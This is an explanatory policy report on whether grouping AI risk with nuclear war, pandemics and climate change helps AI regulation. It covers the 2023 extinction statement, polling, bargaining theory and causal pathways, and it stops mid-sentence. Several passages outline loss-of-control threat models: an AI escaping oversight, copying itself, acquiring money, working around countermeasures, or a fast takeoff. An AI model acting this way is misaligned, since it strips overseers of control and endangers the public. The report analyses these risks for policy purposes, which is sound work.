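# Does Linking AI Risk to Other Global Threats Help or Hinder Policy Action?

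## What it means to link AI risk to other threats

In May 2023 several hundred researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) "a global priority", alongside nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. The Center is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from AI. Its statement is probably the best-known example of the common practice of presenting AI risk together with other global threats in the hope that governments will act. People who want stricter rules for AI disagree about whether this practice helps them.

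The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatures in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. Many signatories were known for their work on other dangers. Angela Kane was formerly the United Nations' High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Alan Robock is a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and Bill McKibben is a prominent environmentalist. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated the statement.

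Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, explained several choices behind the sentence. He told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports his further point that longer statements invite objections to small details. In the press release, Hendrycks argued that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, so early preparation for AI made sense, and that countries had already cooperated to reduce nuclear risks. The Center gave no reason in either document for leaving climate change out of the sentence.

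Readers offered their own explanations for why the statement left out climate change. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the launch thread on an effective altruism forum, one commenter thought the omission "tactically correct" because many people would refuse to rank AI with climate change. Another thought AI was more like pathogens and nuclear weapons, since fewer actors are involved and the harm may come abruptly. Neither commenter wrote on behalf of the organisers.

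"AI risk" in this debate covers several dangers, and Hendrycks himself spoke of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, in an email quoted by Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*. Three of them matter most for policy:

- **Loss of control** is the possibility that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop it. Krueger described the mechanism to the parliamentarians. Developers grow such systems through training and do not fully understand the result. They can instil goals only approximately, and a small error might lead a system much smarter than people to take the resources people need to survive.
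- **Misuse for mass harm** needs no such failure. The system does what its user asks, and the user wants, say, a pathogen or a way into a power grid.
- **Military escalation** is the danger that armed forces hand warning, targeting or launch decisions to AI, and that a crisis then turns into a war faster than anyone can intervene.

Biased decisions and lost jobs fall outside the term. For that reason, some critics thought the signatories had their priorities wrong. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Meyer quoted, wanted attention on the harm that corporations already do "in the name of 'A.I.'"

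### Four kinds of linking

"Linking" can refer to four different acts, and much of the disagreement about it comes from confusing them. To see how they differ, suppose a government wants a law requiring companies to test their most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and show a regulator the results before release.

In negotiation, *issue linkage* means making agreement or enforcement on one issue depend on another. The government in the example might want a rival power to adopt the same testing law, while the rival cares more about limits on missiles. The government could offer the missile limits on condition that the rival requires the tests. If the rival later stopped testing, the limits would lapse too. Discussing missiles and AI at the same summit is not issue linkage unless the governments make one depend on the other.

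A *policy package* combines measures on different problems into one proposal for approval. The testing law might become one chapter of a bill that also requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders for dangerous sequences and funds a stockpile of protective masks. Legislators vote on the whole bill, so a member who wants only the masks has to accept the tests too, and a member who objects to the cost of the masks has a reason to vote against the tests. Once the bill has passed, a later parliament can change its chapters separately, for example by repealing the screening rule but keeping the tests.

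In *threat grouping*, speakers name several dangers together without trading one for another. A minister might introduce the testing law, unchanged, in a speech about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's statement groups threats in this way. A website's layout can too. The Columbia Journalism Review described how the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine known for its Doomsday Clock, places its "Disruptive Technologies" tab beside tabs for nuclear risk, biosecurity and climate change. In an analysis for Scientific American, three researchers also included climate change, asking how AI might exploit it, along with nuclear war and pathogens, to wipe out humanity. Speakers can therefore choose which threats to group with AI, and people dispute those choices. The nuclear comparison has drawn criticism, for example in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat*.

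A *cross-movement alliance* joins organisations with different main causes. An AI safety group and a nuclear disarmament campaign might lobby together for the testing law, sharing staff and mailing lists, without changing the law or the public arguments for it. McKibben's signature is not an alliance, because he signed as an individual and did not commit any climate organisation to do anything for AI safety.

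In practice these acts often occur together. Allies may press for a package and promote it with a list of threats. But the mechanisms differ enough that evidence about one applies poorly to the others. For example, an experiment on how voters react to a speech has little bearing on whether a conditional offer would change a foreign ministry's position.

### Three claims about its effects

Those who favour linking expect it to *broaden support*. This requires people, organisations or governments that care about another threat but do not yet back action on AI. Linking must change their position, either because the comparison persuades them or because a deal gives them something they want. It must also gain more supporters than it drives away.

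Scientists from many fields signed the 2023 statement, which mentioned pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI, but the link to those threats may not be why they signed. The organisers had also removed every policy demand, and Hendrycks credited the statement's brevity with holding the group together. Because everyone signed the same wording, nobody can tell how much the mention of other threats contributed.

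Polls on the statement have the same defect. No group in them read a version about AI alone, so the results don't show what the comparison adds. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reported in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 70% agreement with the identical wording among 1,001 American voters in July 2023, and roughly 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Agreement thus varied widely depending on who was asked. Rethink Priorities listed an experiment to test the effect of the comparison among the research still to do.

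Opponents of linking fear that it *dilutes attention*. They argue that the public's attention, legislators' time and campaigners' money are limited in the months when a decision is made, and that AI competes with the other threats for them. For the argument to hold, naming the threats together must also shift some of these resources away from AI, and the loss must exceed any new attention the combination attracts.

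One worry about linking AI risk to other threats is that it could draw attention away from either AI or the other threats. Meyer asked McKibben why he had signed the statement, given the risk of "taking oxygen away" from the climate cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was always hopeful that it might deal with one of these challenges in time. His answer explains why he signed but doesn't address whether the causes compete for attention. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the pandemic was still going on, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun, whereas they thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some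 way off. By this reasoning, people who see AI listed with other emergencies may rank it last. In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, the reason people most often gave for rejecting the statement was that other priorities mattered more. The strength of the urgency argument depends on how soon runaway AI might arrive, and Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people across the board, was about five years away.

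The remaining claim is that linking *invites partisan sorting*, the process by which views on an issue come to line up with party membership. This claim depends on more premises than the other two. The other threat, or the organisation that campaigns on it, must already divide the parties. Voters or politicians must notice the link and treat it as a party cue, a signal of which side their party is on. They must then change their view of AI rather than ignore the cue. Finally, the resulting partisan gap, the difference in support between the two parties' voters, must deprive the policy of votes it needs.

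Commenters have argued about climate change in these terms. One participant in the launch thread predicted that in the United States a comparison with climate would draw attacks from the left, which would suspect AI campaigners of caring too little about the climate, and from the right, which would conclude that AI risk was equally political. A reader of the Rethink Priorities survey thought that leaving climate out had done the damage, perhaps by giving the statement a right-wing tinge. David Moss, who wrote up the survey, replied that nobody knew the direction or the size of the effect. These are guesses by interested readers, but they illustrate a weakness in the simple case for silence, because an omission can also serve as a cue.

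Partisan sorting is not inevitable either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, from the American right, signed a later statement against building superintelligence for now, as did Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations. But agreement among prominent signatories does not show that voters agree, and the signatories may agree on a warning while their parties fight over any law that follows.

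All three claims can be true of the same campaign, because they concern different audiences and different stages of policymaking. In an invented example, the sponsors of the testing law recruit a climate organisation and a biosecurity institute, and the partners issue a joint appeal. The coalition gains members and lobbyists, so support among organisations broadens. But the legislative committee now has three threats on its agenda, and it gives AI only two of its six days of hearings. Among voters, the two parties are equal in size, and 55% of each favoured the law at the start. After the appeal, 80% of one party's voters favour it and 40% of the other's. Overall support has risen from 55% to 60%, but a partisan gap of 40 points has opened. If the law needs votes from both parties, its chances may well have fallen. A poll that reported only the national average would still make the campaign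 look successful.

### What counts as policy action

Policy action means that a government adopts a law, rule or agreement that is strict enough to matter and lasts. Linking AI risk to other threats could help with one of these requirements and hurt another, so public support, salience, adoption and durability need to be measured separately.

*Public support* is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a policy. That share depends on what the question is about. In early 2023 a Monmouth poll found 55% of Americans very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten human existence. Moss objected that such a question mixes a feeling with a belief, and his organisation asked for probabilities as well. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, and 13% put it at zero. Agreeing with a general statement is also different from supporting a testing law. Rethink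 Priorities cautioned that people may back regulation while remaining sceptical of AI safety as a cause, and that people who support the cause may oppose a rule that has drawbacks.

*Salience* is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. A voter may support mandatory tests but never consider them when choosing a candidate. Politicians can safely neglect a policy with this kind of support, so a campaign that raises support but lowers salience may achieve nothing.

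One can check *adoption* in the statute book, but one also has to look at how strict the law is, including what it obliges companies to do and what happens to a model that fails a test. Krueger told the parliamentarians that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a law that lets companies release any model that passes these tests could win a large majority and change very little.

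*Durability* takes longest to observe. A rule may survive a change of government, or a new majority may repeal it, cut the regulator's funding or stop enforcing it. Partisan sorting is a particular danger to durability because a party has less reason to keep a law that the other party passed alone.

The history of the 2023 statement shows how much these measures can differ. The statement still served as an endorsement in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited its signatories as experts whose warnings deserve to be taken seriously. But Krueger told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he had hoped for more of a reaction from governments. He had joined the founding team of the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, a government body for studying these risks, and soon left, partly because he thought its technical research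 and safety testing inadequate to the danger. Krueger holds governments to a high standard, since he wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do. An official who counted the Institute's creation as policy action would judge the response more favorably.

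## When threats are connected and when they are only listed together

A government that fully accepts the 2023 statement still has to decide what to do about it. If AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war only because each could kill an enormous number of people, each needs its own policy. But if AI makes a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, part of the work of controlling AI belongs in laboratories and military command centres, and the people who already work there have a reason to care about it.

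Threats have a *causal connection* when one makes another more likely or worse. One test is to imagine taking one of them away. If an army removed AI from its missile-warning system and the chance of a mistaken launch fell, then AI had been adding to the nuclear danger. Threats that share only a *resemblance* fail this test. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, said that AI, like climate change, might be "a slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions. Even if the comparison is fair, stopping global warming tomorrow would not protect those institutions from AI. Threats can also be listed together when they have no connection and hardly any resemblance. Several reports discuss asteroids alongside AI only because either could do global damage.

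A third factor can also worsen two threats at once. For instance, distrust between the United States and China could make a nuclear crisis harder to settle and tempt both countries to skip AI safety tests. Reducing that distrust would help with both problems, but a rule about missiles would not make any AI system safer.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) looked for causal connections that do not depend on AI becoming as capable as people. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "risk factor", a situation that may not itself destroy humanity's future but makes such a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed that AI already acts as a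 risk factor by shifting power among states, companies and citizens, and by making information less reliable. For example, a race to build AI could discourage countries from cooperating on other dangers and raise the chance of armed conflict. They presented these pathways as a hypothesis and did not estimate how much any of them adds to the risk. They also left out most of AI's benefits, so their analysis cannot show whether AI raises or lowers the other risks overall.

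### A framework for the causal pathways

The most detailed recent account is *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs. FAS spent 18 months on the project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and more than 300 people attended the workshops. The Institute also paid for the work, which is a reason for some caution about the report's call for governments to pay attention to AI.

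The report uses a formula from national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. *Threat* means the people who might cause harm, with their intentions and abilities, *vulnerability* means the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and *consequence* means the damage. Because the terms are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the risk, so a government can start with whichever is easiest to change. Mass vaccination, for example, has left far fewer people for the polio virus to infect, even though the virus still exists.

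FAS warns against taking the formula literally, because the terms affect one another. If half of all DNA suppliers began to screen their orders, a determined attacker could buy from the other half, and the risk would fall by much less than half. AI makes this problem worse because it can change all the terms at once. It can also blur the distinction between them. Poor oversight of a very capable AI system is a vulnerability, but it would also create a new threat if it let the system escape control.

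### Nuclear war and military AI

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without being given control of the weapons. Suppose an AI-based warning system mistakes an unusual sensor reading for incoming missiles. The officers on duty cannot see how the system reached its conclusion. Because the system works quickly, their superiors expect a quick answer, and nobody has time to check another source. The country puts its forces on alert. The rival's systems detect the change, and its officers take it for preparation for an attack. FAS regards this loss of time for deliberation as the most significant way current AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers.

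A conventional attack aided by military AI can also start the chain. AI might help an air force find and strike a radar station that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the other side might conclude that its nuclear arsenal is the real target. Even when leaders learn that they acted on an error, they may refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls the use of AI in nuclear command and communications the most serious long-term risk in this area. Armed forces are considering some of these uses. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the head of US Strategic Command said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear weapons, but that AI might conceivably become part of the systems that support that decision.

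The evidence for this pathway is partly historical and partly theoretical. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. The incident shows that a machine's error can bring a nuclear crisis close and that a sceptical person can prevent it. But it involved no modern AI, and one case cannot show how often an officer would overrule an AI system today. No country has fired a nuclear missile at another, so developers would have to train and test an AI warning system largely on simulations. FAS describes the empirical evidence as thin and recommends wargames to study how people would behave.

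AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* dismisses the idea that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon, but argues that AI is making humans more likely to start one. Much of the nuclear danger has nothing to do with AI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, points out that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with tactical weapons that planners consider "more usable" in a regional war.

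The pathway supports limits on one use of AI. Armed forces can keep it out of launch decisions, test warning systems against deliberate deception, and give officers the time, information and authority to overrule the machine. Governments can keep hotlines open to explain a strange military move before the other side reacts. FAS stresses that a person who approves whatever the system recommends does not provide real control. The US-China understanding on human control of nuclear weapons covers only the last step, so a president could make the final decision personally and still be acting on an AI system's mistake. Comparing AI to the atomic bomb would lead to different policies, such as limits on who may build advanced AI at all. Those may be good policies, but the danger of false alarms is not a reason to adopt them.

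FAS thinks AI is unlikely to help terrorists build an advanced nuclear weapon in the near term, but it might help them find radioactive material and plan a "dirty bomb", which spreads the material with conventional explosives. The obvious way to prevent this is to guard the material.

Nuclear-armed states might also come into conflict over AI itself. FAS argues that if leaders believed a rival was about to gain a permanent lead in AI, they might relax their own safety rules or try to disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure first. This risk depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong, so governments have a reason to share information about their progress. Keeping AI out of missile-warning systems would not reduce this risk.

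### Pandemics and cyberattacks

An AI system could give someone knowledge they need to make a biological weapon by helping them choose a pathogen, suggesting changes that would make it spread more easily, and planning experiments. The attacker would still need materials and the practical laboratory skills that people learn by doing and seldom write down. In May 2026, FAS judged that AI could meaningfully lower the information barrier but that the practical barriers remained significant.

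The evidence is therefore better for the early steps than for the later ones. Developers can test what a model knows about biology, but they cannot tell from a high score how much more likely an attack has become. A model that gives excellent help with an easy step may add little danger. FAS wants governments to build their tests around the steps an attacker must complete, find out which steps stop most people, and estimate how much AI helps with those.

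AI developers can restrict dangerous biological abilities in their models and protect the models from theft. Governments can act at later stages by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, improving the detection of outbreaks, and preparing vaccines and treatments. FAS notes that such measures are worthwhile even if the most extreme predictions about AI prove wrong. Screening would also stop an attacker who had never used AI, and better detection would help in a natural outbreak.

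Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and FAS considers them perhaps the most immediate route to a very bad outcome. AI can search software for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and adjust when defenders respond. Some direct evidence comes from a November 2025 Anthropic report, cited by FAS, on the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a shorter briefing for policymakers, adds that fully autonomous operations remain limited. The same abilities also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so much depends on who gets them first. FAS suggests giving hospitals, power companies and other vetted defenders early access to new models, along with older precautions such as backups and separate networks.

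Some of these measures, such as secure networks and DNA screening, would also hinder an AI system that escaped human control. FAS points out that such a system could break into computers, copy itself, obtain money or pursue a biological attack without an army of robots, much as human attackers might. To suggest the possible scale of the damage, FAS compares it to the NotPetya computer worm, which cost more than $10 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost more than $10 trillion. But neither the worm nor the virus could plan, and FAS acknowledges that a rogue AI might do far more harm than either.

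### Climate change

The FAS workshops did not cover climate change. AI's most direct physical connection to it is the large amount of electricity that data centres use, which adds to greenhouse gas emissions when it comes from fossil fuels. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that data centres and data networks accounted for about 1% of energy-related emissions. That figure covers far more than AI, but it also predates much of the recent construction. The link clearly exists, but its future size depends on how much computing companies do and which power stations supply it. The effects of using AI are harder to add up, because it can help an oil company find new wells and also help a factory save energy.

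The policies for reducing AI's emissions are familiar from the rest of climate policy: cleaner power, more efficient chips and models, and a price or limit on emissions. They do nothing about loss of control. A model trained entirely on wind power would be just as hard to control as one trained on coal power. Likewise, a law requiring safety tests before release would barely change a data centre's emissions.

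A cap on total computing would affect both climate change and the risk of losing control of AI. FAS treats restrictions on advanced chips as a way to limit the most capable AI, and fewer chips would also use less electricity. But officials would design the cap differently for each purpose. Emissions affect the climate equally whether they come from one huge training run or a million small tasks, while the risk of losing control depends most on the few most capable systems. Residents who oppose a new data centre may be worried about either risk, or only about the noise and their electricity bills.

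AI may also affect the climate through politics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists expects AI-generated falsehoods to hinder efforts to deal with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Governments had trouble agreeing on emissions long before deepfakes existed, and FAS describes the effects of AI on public information as diffuse and hard to measure. If the Bulletin is right, the remedy is rules for AI and social media platforms, which would not make a powerful AI system easier to shut down.

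### The nuclear-winter argument

A resemblance can still be a good guide to policy if the two threats share the features that matter. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the 2023 statement used the wrong nuclear comparison, because placing AI beside nuclear war encourages people to imagine sudden, total destruction. The article recommends a comparison with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, temperatures drop and harvests fail, so people starve in countries that no bomb has hit. The harm passes from one system to another, and nobody can predict its full extent. The article argues that AI is already causing this kind of disruption through disinformation, polarising algorithms and fake media. It also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous behaviour of the nuclear arms race.

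The comparison suits some forms of AI risk well. FAS describes a "gradual disempowerment" scenario, in which people hand decisions to AI systems piece by piece until they have little influence over their governments and economies. No single failure would mark the disaster. Research on nuclear winter also considers what people can do after the first damage. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* reviews studies of moving crops, growing seaweed, building greenhouses and making protein in bioreactors. These studies suggest that neither physics nor current technology would prevent people from producing enough food, and that distribution would be among the main difficulties. For AI, the equivalent would be hospitals and power grids that can keep running when their software fails.

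Nuclear winter has a clear trigger, nuclear war, whereas disinformation and polarisation do not. Preventing the war also prevents the winter, so the comparison gives no reason to worry less about a single catastrophic event. The article's examples also address a different concern from the 2023 statement, whose signatories were worried about extinction. A reader could accept everything the article says about fake media and still fear that a future system will escape control within days. FAS calls the rapid version a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems automate AI research and soon produce successors that nobody can control. A capable AI system or its user might also look for ways around the measures people take against it, which smoke cannot do. The choice between the two nuclear comparisons therefore depends on whether one expects AI to fail slowly or fast, and the comparisons cannot settle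 that.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) explains that some war scenarios now involve a limited nuclear exchange that might stay below the threshold for an irreversible winter. The magazine asked experts whether studying such scenarios makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and whether a safe threshold exists when any exchange could escalate. Regulators who set a level of AI capability below which companies may proceed freely should expect similar questions.

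Some parts of nuclear policy apply to AI better than others. Hotlines and agreed warnings before military exercises reduce misunderstanding between governments, and should do so whether it starts with a radar or an AI model. Organisations have also learned from nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers how to report near misses and stop work when something looks wrong. AI companies can copy these habits, although FAS cautions that they developed inside tightly controlled organisations, whereas AI passes through many companies and countries.

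The material controls used for nuclear weapons carry over only partly to AI. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips because they are physical objects. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original and share it with thousands of people, which is impossible with a warhead. Verification is also harder. Arms treaties such as New START limited weapons that inspectors could count, but outsiders cannot easily check that an officer really examines an AI system's advice before following it. AI also involves many more people, and FAS emphasises that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start.

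Deterrence is the most misleading part of the comparison. It works by threatening an opponent who can be located and has something to lose. An AI system that had escaped control might meet neither condition, and whoever released an engineered virus might remain unknown.

### The Doomsday Clock

Nuclear scientists also created the best-known list of global threats. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947 as a warning about nuclear war. Midnight stands for global catastrophe, and the Bulletin first set the Clock at seven minutes to midnight, according to People's World's *Doomsday Clock hits 85 seconds to midnight, humanity races toward apocalypse* (2026). The Bulletin later added climate change and then AI, and it now gives a single time for all of them.

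On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the main reasons. The nuclear section of the Bulletin's statement adds that three military conflicts in 2025 carried a risk of nuclear escalation. On AI, the Bulletin cited its use in military command, its possible use in designing new pathogens and its corruption of public information. It also criticised the American administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety.

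Most of these reasons concern causal connections, so the Clock is more than a list. In a passage that Science Japan quotes, the Bulletin also names a common cause, blaming competition between great powers for undermining the cooperation that all these dangers require. But the Clock's single time cannot show how much each threat contributed. If a country passed a strict AI testing law in the same month as a nuclear treaty expired, the Clock might well move forward. This also makes it hard to compare the Clock's times across years. AI Frontiers notes that the Clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the Bulletin was not counting AI then.

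The statement's detailed section on AI does not mention loss of control. Similarly, the only chapter on AI in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report is about military decision-making, alongside chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. When organisations that know other threats well add AI to their lists, they may focus on the parts of it that relate to their own subject. Campaigners who worry mainly about loss of control could then find that grouping threats draws attention to AI, but to other problems with it.

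### The 2022 Act and the RAND assessment

US law groups global threats together. Pielke recounts in *Global Existential Risks* that Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with bipartisan support. The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would end in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk more broadly, to include events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of both kinds of risk over the next 30 years.

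Henry Willis and colleagues at RAND assessed six dangers in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) lists them as AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, Willis and colleagues described the causes and uncertainties, judged whether the risk would change in the next decade and, where feasible, estimated its likelihood and consequences. They also collected ways to reduce each risk, according to the abstract in a Spanish-language library record, *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*.

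The chapter on AI covers how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage. It also covers AI's own dangers, including the disruption of government, the economy and infrastructure, and "global human disempowerment", a heading close to the concern about loss of control. In this respect the assessment is broader than the Doomsday Clock statement. The assessment groups six dangers together without treating them as equally severe. A review on the website of AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that it did not identify climate change as an existential risk.

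However, the Act has produced only modest policy action on AI. It led to a government-sponsored account of the danger, which officials can cite when they ask for money or new powers. The assessment did not require AI developers to test or withhold a model, and its publication does not show that any agency changed its plans. Both parties may have found the Act easier to support because studying six risks together commits nobody to a costly rule about any of them.

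### One category or several

The case for treating these threats as one category is strongest in forecasting. *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, urges governments to study extreme risks together and to improve their research and forecasting for all of them. Every ministry faces the same problem with rare disasters, because there are few past cases to learn from. A joint team can also notice connections that specialists miss. A health ministry may know a great deal about pathogens but not follow what new AI models can do, while the officials who test those models may know little about laboratories. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) argues for combining several lines of research in this way to answer practical questions.

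Some preparations also help with several disasters. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, lists larger stocks of food and other supplies, stronger support networks between countries, and plans to protect people and knowledge so that survivors could rebuild. A food reserve would be useful after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or a collapse in trade. But GiveWell said it did not have a strong understanding of how far more money would reduce the risks.

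The single category stops being useful for prevention. Astronomers can look for asteroids, and inspectors can count missiles, but neither skill helps an official decide whether an AI model is safe to release. The Global Challenges Foundation, which favours joint international management of these risks, notes that the Greenland ice sheet "does not respond to threats but to temperature." AI companies, however, respond to threats, laws, lawsuits and subsidies.

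Even shared preparations may do less for AI than for the other dangers. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, one of its staff wrote that for every global catastrophe they knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI, extinction was much less likely than a disaster that left survivors. Food stocks and protected knowledge help survivors. If AI is the exception, a government that based its budget on what helps against most threats would spend too much on recovery and too little on preventing loss of control. Misuse of AI is different, because an AI-assisted pandemic would leave many survivors who needed food and medicine.

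Loose categories can also cause problems within AI policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) warned that public debate swings between present-day bias and speculation about extinction, and that catastrophic risks with serious consequences for national security often fall between the two. Adding pandemics and climate change to that debate would not make the categories clearer.

The FAS recommendations suggest a workable division of labour. They begin with capacities that every part of government could use, such as technical staff, channels for sharing warnings, and crisis exercises. They then add measures for particular dangers, including DNA screening for biological attacks, protection of model files against theft, and shutdown mechanisms for autonomous systems. A joint office for catastrophic risk could run the exercises and manage the food reserve. Legislators would still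 have to pass the AI testing law separately, and supporters of the food reserve might have no interest in that law.

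## Issue linkage in bargaining between states

A government with no interest in limiting AI may still agree to a limit if it gets something it wants in return. Theorists give two main reasons why such issue linkage might produce agreements that separate talks could not. It can persuade both governments to sign, and it can persuade them to comply afterwards, though a deal can succeed at one and not the other. Conconi (2018) calls these two effects negotiation linkage and enforcement linkage in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economic theory.

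### How two unacceptable proposals can make a deal

Suppose state A leads in AI and fears an accident abroad, so it wants both countries to limit the training of the most capable models. State B is behind and expects the limit to keep it there. B would like access to A's advanced technology, which A would rather keep to itself. The table shows how much each state would gain or lose compared with no agreement.

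| Proposal | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| AI limit | +5 | −2 |
| Technology access | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +3 | +2 |
| A third issue | −4 | +1 |
| All three together | −1 | +3 |

B rejects the AI limit if it is offered by itself, and A rejects the access deal if it is offered by itself, but the two together leave both states better off. Each state's own column only has to add up to more than zero, so there is no need to compare A's points with B's.

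Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, took this reasoning from the economic theory of exchange. Two people can both gain from a swap if each prefers what the other has, and governments can swap concessions in the same way. Paying B to accept the AI limit would be simpler, but Conconi notes that governments rarely make direct payments of this kind.

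Tollison and Willett observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of the time seemed to be attempts by countries to extend their bargaining power from one area into others, rather than to find mutual gains. Suppose B already has the technology, worth 4 to it, and A threatens to cut off access unless B accepts the AI limit, which would lose it 2. B signs because losing 2 is better than losing 4, but it is worse off than before A raised the subject. Mutually beneficial deals and threats are both issue linkage, but a government that signed under threat has a strong reason to find another supplier and then leave the agreement.

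The third issue in the table shows how a negotiator can ask for too much. If B also insists that A withdraw some missiles, B's total would rise by only 1, while A's would fall by 4, from +3 to −1. A walks out, and B loses the +2 it could have had. Dropping the missile demand would make the deal worthwhile for both sides again, an example of the subtraction in the title of James Sebenius's 1983 article *Negotiation Arithmetic: Adding and Subtracting Issues and Parties*.

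New parties can help or hurt in the same way. If A's chip factories depend on machines from state C, A may be unable to promise access without C's consent. C then has a veto, but it may also be able to offer something B wants. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that Sebenius, as well as Tollison and Willett, emphasised that negotiating costs rise as a deal grows. Conconi thinks these costs help explain why trade agreements among a few countries cover more subjects than worldwide ones.

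Naming threats together does not create any of these trades. If both governments signed a declaration on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, B would still lose 2 from the AI limit and get nothing in return.

New knowledge, however, can change how much each government values a deal. Haas (1980) argued in *Why Collaborate?* that governments redefine issues and link them as their knowledge and objectives change. His examples were money, the oceans and technology transfer. A purely tactical link, such as technology in exchange for an AI limit, needs no common understanding of either subject and lasts as long as each side wants what it is getting. A link based on shared knowledge forms when governments come to believe that one problem affects the other. If B's own scientists concluded that AI could cause false alarms in B's missile-warning system, B might see a limit on military AI as a benefit and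 accept it without a concession from A. A list of threats does not provide such evidence by itself, although the experts who draft it may exchange some.

### Keeping the bargain

No court can force a great power to keep a promise, so an agreement lasts only while it is in each government's interest. Economists usually study this problem with a game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two states do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better still by cheating while the other cooperates. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they expect to keep playing, each may cooperate for fear of losing the other's cooperation later. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved that states playing several of these games at once can sometimes cooperate in a game where cooperation would not be in their interest if they played it alone.

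Whether a state cheats depends on two quantities. One is the temptation, meaning what it would gain this year by cheating. The other is the future loss, meaning the value of the cooperation that cheating would end. Suppose cooperation is worth *g* a year, and the state gives each year a weight of *δ* relative to the year before. Economists call *δ* the discount factor. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the future loss is

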